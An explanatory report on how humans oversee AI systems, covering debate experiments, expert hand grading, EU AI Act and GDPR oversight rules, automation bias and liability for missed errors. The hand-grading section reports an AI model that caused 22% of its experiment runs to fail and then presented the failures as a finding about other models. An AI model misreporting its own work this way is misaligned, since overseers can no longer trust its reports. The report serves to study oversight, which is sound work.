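In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than their judges. The hope is that when one model makes a false argument, its opponent will point out the flaw, and the judge will recognise it even if they couldn't have found it alone.

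*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, whether true or false.

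| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly improved judges' answers, but a single adviser did not. Even after the debate, individual judges were not clearly better than guessing, which would have given 50%. The judges who read debates also started ten points lower than those with an adviser, so they had more errors to correct. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final results could be due to chance.

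Voting helped more than discussion. In the groups that met to discuss the debates, accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after. Confidence was also informative, since 74% of judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right. An organisation could accept an answer when several judges independently agree with high confidence, and send the rest to an expert.

Debate can also protect people who were right to begin with. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19 and reports that judges with mainstream views changed from a correct to an incorrect answer in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, but in only 8.6% of sessions with a debate. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, by contrast, opposing arguments in a single round neither helped nor misled raters, who may have ignored the arguments.

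A debate exposes an error only if one of the debaters can detect it. Two copies of the same model have the same information, so if that information doesn't include a medicine's danger to patients with a rare condition, neither copy will raise it. Using different models helps only if they have different information. The judge can also have blind spots, which a debater could exploit if it learns which arguments people find convincing.

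Carro and colleagues found that replacing the human judges with AI models, which would be cheaper, worked much less reliably. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

AI judges on a panel often gave in to the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. When they did not have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, this pattern reversed. Anyone using several AI judges should therefore choose different models and collect their votes separately.

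### What hand grading finds

Human judgement can still reveal faults that automatic scores miss, especially when people know the work well. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met this standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's benchmark index with roughly equal scores, but Astra scored 65% in the hand grading, 17 points less than Fable.

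*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round that shows what the graders could see. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check might confirm that the experiment ran and that the 22% figure was correct, but a researcher who has run such experiments would suspect that the limit caused the failures.

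Both leading models in that round scored 65%, and Hong and colleagues stress that such a score still means a failed task. The models may have met mainly the easier requirements, and a person would have had to find and correct the remaining mistakes. The graders also judged against their own organisation's standards, so a model could lose points for work that another employer would accept.

Human graders have also found that AI usually falls short of professionals on freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which people compare an AI's work with a paid professional's on projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best result when the test began was 2.5%, so a judgement about what AI can't do may soon be out of date.

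This kind of grading takes expert time, but an organisation can grade just a few complete pieces of work for each type of task and use the results to decide where people still need to check closely. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch has since partly automated that step in its own work.

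## What the law requires and who answers for a missed error

The law requires organisations to appoint a human reviewer for some uses of AI, even if their own tests show that reviewers catch few errors. When a reviewer misses an error that harms someone, a court or an employer may have to decide who is to blame. Reviewers know this, and the blame they expect affects how they check the AI's outputs.

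### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) has to make sure that the people overseeing it can:

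- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but the article sets no minimum catch rate, time per check or limit on workload. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

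The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the two main dates.

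| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use by then, intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other systems already in use by then | Only after a significant change in design |

A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14, as long as nobody changes the design significantly. The same regulation also weakened a duty that already applied to all providers and deployers. They used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to support staff in developing that understanding.

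The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, an organisation cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, since human involvement is a requirement for systems in that category.

### When a human step does not count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

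An organization could try to get around Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer decides. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes guidelines from European data protection authorities that rule out "fabricating human involvement" for this purpose. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority AEPD, says the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who sees only a score and an "approve" button would not meet these criteria.

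In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. Banks use this score when deciding whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment as applying even when the person at the bank has full power to decide otherwise. An organisation could therefore comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

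Outsiders will find it hard to prove that a person really made a decision. A loan officer who departs from the AI's score in only two of 1,000 cases may be rubber-stamping, or the score may be very good. The best evidence is a record of what else the officer looked at, especially facts that were not part of the score.

The Commission has proposed weakening Article 22. Member states left this proposal out of a draft compromise, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

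Guidance from the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial centre with its own data protection rules, is more specific about how to detect rubber-stamping. It tells organisations to monitor how often and why reviewers accept or reject the AI's output, and to flag reviewers who routinely agree with it. Routine agreement does not prove rubber-stamping, but unlike a general demand for "meaningful" review, the guidance gives an inspector something specific to check.

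### Who has to prevent automation bias

To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs among reviewers working for the deployer. The provider controls the screen design and instructions, while the deployer controls other causes of the bias, such as workload, training and whether reviewers have to answer for results. Even if the provider designs an excellent screen, the deployer could still contribute to the bias by giving each reviewer 600 outputs a day.

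Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should still have to make reviewers aware of it, to the extent that the deployers control its causes. They reason that the "training" and "support" in Article 26 only make sense in light of Article 14. They call this reading plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

Providers may also comply in ways that do little good. The easiest way is to add a paragraph to the manual stating that people tend to trust computers too much. A provider could also make the system express doubt so often that reviewers reject far more outputs. This would make the provider look careful, but the false alarms would harm the deployer and the people whose correct results were rejected.

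The duty is hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that an authority could treat automation bias as evidence that the provider or deployer had failed, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But a single wrong approval does not prove bias. In the insurer's test described earlier, the AI may have misled reviewers on only about half of the errors they missed, and a court dealing with one claim could not tell whether the AI had misled the reviewer on that claim.

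Proving bias requires evidence from many decisions or an experiment, and re-creating a workplace for an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the records, such as the times at which reviewers approved outputs. An organisation that tests its reviewers with planted errors would have much better evidence, but it may hesitate to run these tests if a claimant could later use a low catch rate in court. Regulators could reduce this problem by counting regular tests, and prompt action on bad results, in the organisation's favour.

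Sometimes nobody knows what the right decision was. Suppose a provider states that its hiring system should select women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men, and the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's standard. Yet inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage. An overseer could reasonably accept the list, and it would be very hard to show that they did so because of automation bias.

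Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the AI Act, still being prepared, should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI and bind both providers and deployers. They consider testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers will require such expensive testing.

### The argument that oversight rules legitimise bad systems

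In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by giving flawed systems an appearance of safety. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

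Suppose a benefits agency buys a system to detect fraud, and 20% of the resulting accusations are against innocent people. After protests, the agency promises that a caseworker will review every accusation. If caseworkers clear one in ten of the innocent people, 18% of the original accusations are wrong and still go ahead. The promise may have ended the protests even though the review protects few of the people wrongly accused.

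Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight the agency proposes. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Utah's prescribing pilot applies part of this idea by requiring the company to reach set results before physicians reduce their review.

Others have reached similar conclusions about the AI Act. Walter (2023) argues that organisations should rely on human oversight only where there is proof that it prevents harm in the case at hand. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, but also participants in an experiment who did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations. These mixed results are a good reason to test each use separately.

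Requiring proof can also block an improvement. In the insurer's test, reviewers missed most of the AI's errors, but having people decide alone again would have nearly doubled the number of wrong decisions. An agency in this position should justify using the AI by the AI's own accuracy and not count the reviewers as a safeguard.

### Do professionals correct a discriminatory AI?

The Commission's own research centre has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

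The researchers first recruited 528 people to act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which measured how well they would do a job, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI used neither.

Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, for almost 17,000 choices in all. 460 professionals had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Every professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed or how much that applicant had repaid.

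The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. They favoured women without AI, showed no gender bias with the fair AI, and were biased against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. Their own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it.

They did not follow either AI closely, and even when it clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as reluctance to use the AI's advice, not automation bias. But across thousands of choices, this small influence turned a bias in favour of women into one against them. An organisation could easily miss this if it only checked whether reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI.

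The experiment had limits. The stakes were small, and participants never met the applicants. They also had a financial reason to follow whichever AI predicted performance best, and most would have earned more by following either AI completely than they did by choosing for themselves. But employers create similar pressure. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the Joint Research Centre's full report, describes interviews in which participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. It recommends monitoring the combined decisions of people and AI for bias, since testing the AI alone would not reveal the bias people add.

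### Reasons for human review apart from accuracy

Defenders of human oversight can accept all this evidence and still want a person involved. If an official signs a decision to take a child into care, a court can ask that official for reasons, and a superior can discipline the official if the reasons are bad. Parents can explain circumstances that the forms don't cover. On this view, people have a right to be heard by someone who can understand them and change the decision, even if a machine working alone would make slightly fewer mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act may reflect a similar choice, since it warns overseers about trusting AI too much but not about trusting it too little.

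An experiment published by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley in 1990 supports part of this case. Students thought the procedure fairest when they could comment on a work target before the experimenter set it. Those who could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, still found the procedure fairer than those who could not comment at all. Being heard evidently matters to people even when it doesn't affect the result. The finding also supports Green's worry, because an agency could make people feel fairly treated by giving them a hearing that changes nothing.

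Accountability and the right to be heard depend on a reviewer with real power. A caseworker with 30 seconds per case and no authority to disagree cannot give honest reasons for a decision or respond to new facts. These values also call for a different kind of review from the one that prevents errors. Someone who has lost a benefit needs a hearing with time to present evidence, which a stranger's quick approval before the letter goes out does not provide. A government could guarantee human appeals whatever their effect on accuracy and still require evidence that routine approval prevents errors before anyone counts it as a safeguard.

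### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

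In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but did not recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The safety driver, who had been watching a video on a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

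American accident investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash, so this was not a pure case of a moral crumple zone. But they also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent inattention, which is predictable when someone has to watch a machine that rarely needs help. Punishing only the driver would not change those working conditions for the next one.

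Some accountability improves checking. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. They had access to the correct information, so they could catch their errors. But reviewers who expect blame for errors they cannot detect have a reason to reject anything unusual, or to approve quickly and write notes that make the check look thorough.

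### How malpractice suits could affect doctors

Doctors who overrule an AI may face legal risk for doing so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on mock-jury research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and published in *NEJM AI*. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. The table combines figures from *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2 Minute Medicine, 2025).

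| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% |
| The AI also found nothing, and jurors learned how often its "nothing found" results are wrong | 34.0% |
| The AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the AI's warning clearly counted against the radiologist. In a second scenario, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer.

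These results give doctors a reason to follow the AI's warnings. Suppose an AI flags 60 of 1,000 scans, and ten of those contain a bleed. A radiologist who can confidently dismiss 40 of the 50 false alarms would order 20 follow-up tests, but one who fears a lawsuit might order all 60. Bernstein told Axios that such "defensive medicine" could raise costs and make patients anxious.

Doctors may also have a reason to stop looking when the AI finds nothing. The jurors were most lenient when the AI had missed the same bleed and they knew its error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) presents this as good news for radiologists, and Bettelheim reports that error rates also helped doctors who had disagreed with the AI. But if a doctor is protected in court because a reliable AI also found nothing, that protection could encourage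 the errors of omission that a second look is supposed to prevent.

The jurors read short descriptions rather than sitting through a trial, and there are few real precedents. The radiologist had also missed a real illness in both scenarios, so the results do not show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and harmed a patient with needless treatment. A few verdicts against such doctors could make others less willing to act on the AI's alarms.

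The order of work matters to jurors too. In a later study by Bernstein's team, the AI had again flagged a bleed that the radiologist rejected. One group of jurors was told that the radiologist had read the scan once, and the other that the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it (AJMC, 2026). According to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once.

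Two readings make it legally safer for a radiologist to disagree with the AI, because the radiologist can show an independent judgement. But in the heart-sound trial described earlier, making a judgement first did not help people reject a faulty AI's advice. Hospitals could therefore pay for a second reading that protects doctors in court more reliably than it protects patients from errors.

### Sharing the blame

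Bettelheim also quotes researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The American Medical Association wants laws that shield clinicians when AI products harm patients and require AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. A complete shield would go too far, because it would protect a doctor who had not looked at the scan. Shielding only doctors who followed an agreed procedure would keep the incentive to check without punishing them for errors they could not have seen.

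The EU is moving some of the liability to developers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product will not have to prove its maker was negligent, but they will still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive does not cover discrimination, so it would not help a woman who lost a job because of a biased hiring system.

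| What reviewers expect | Likely effect on checking |
|---|---|
| Blame for any error they approve | They reject more outputs, including correct ones |
| Blame for overruling an AI that was right | They follow its warnings, including false alarms |
| Protection whenever the AI found nothing | They search less for what it missed |
| Protection if they recorded their own judgement first | They find it easier to disagree, but each check takes longer |
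| Blame only for failing to follow a workable procedure | They follow the procedure, so its quality matters most |

An employer can settle much of this in advance by writing down which failures the reviewer, the organisation and the developer each answer for. A measured catch rate is a fair standard for judging reviewers. If good pharmacists catch 60% of wrong medication changes under normal conditions, the hospital has accepted that 40% will get through. It should not discipline a pharmacist for missing one unless the pharmacist skipped a step that colleagues normally take.
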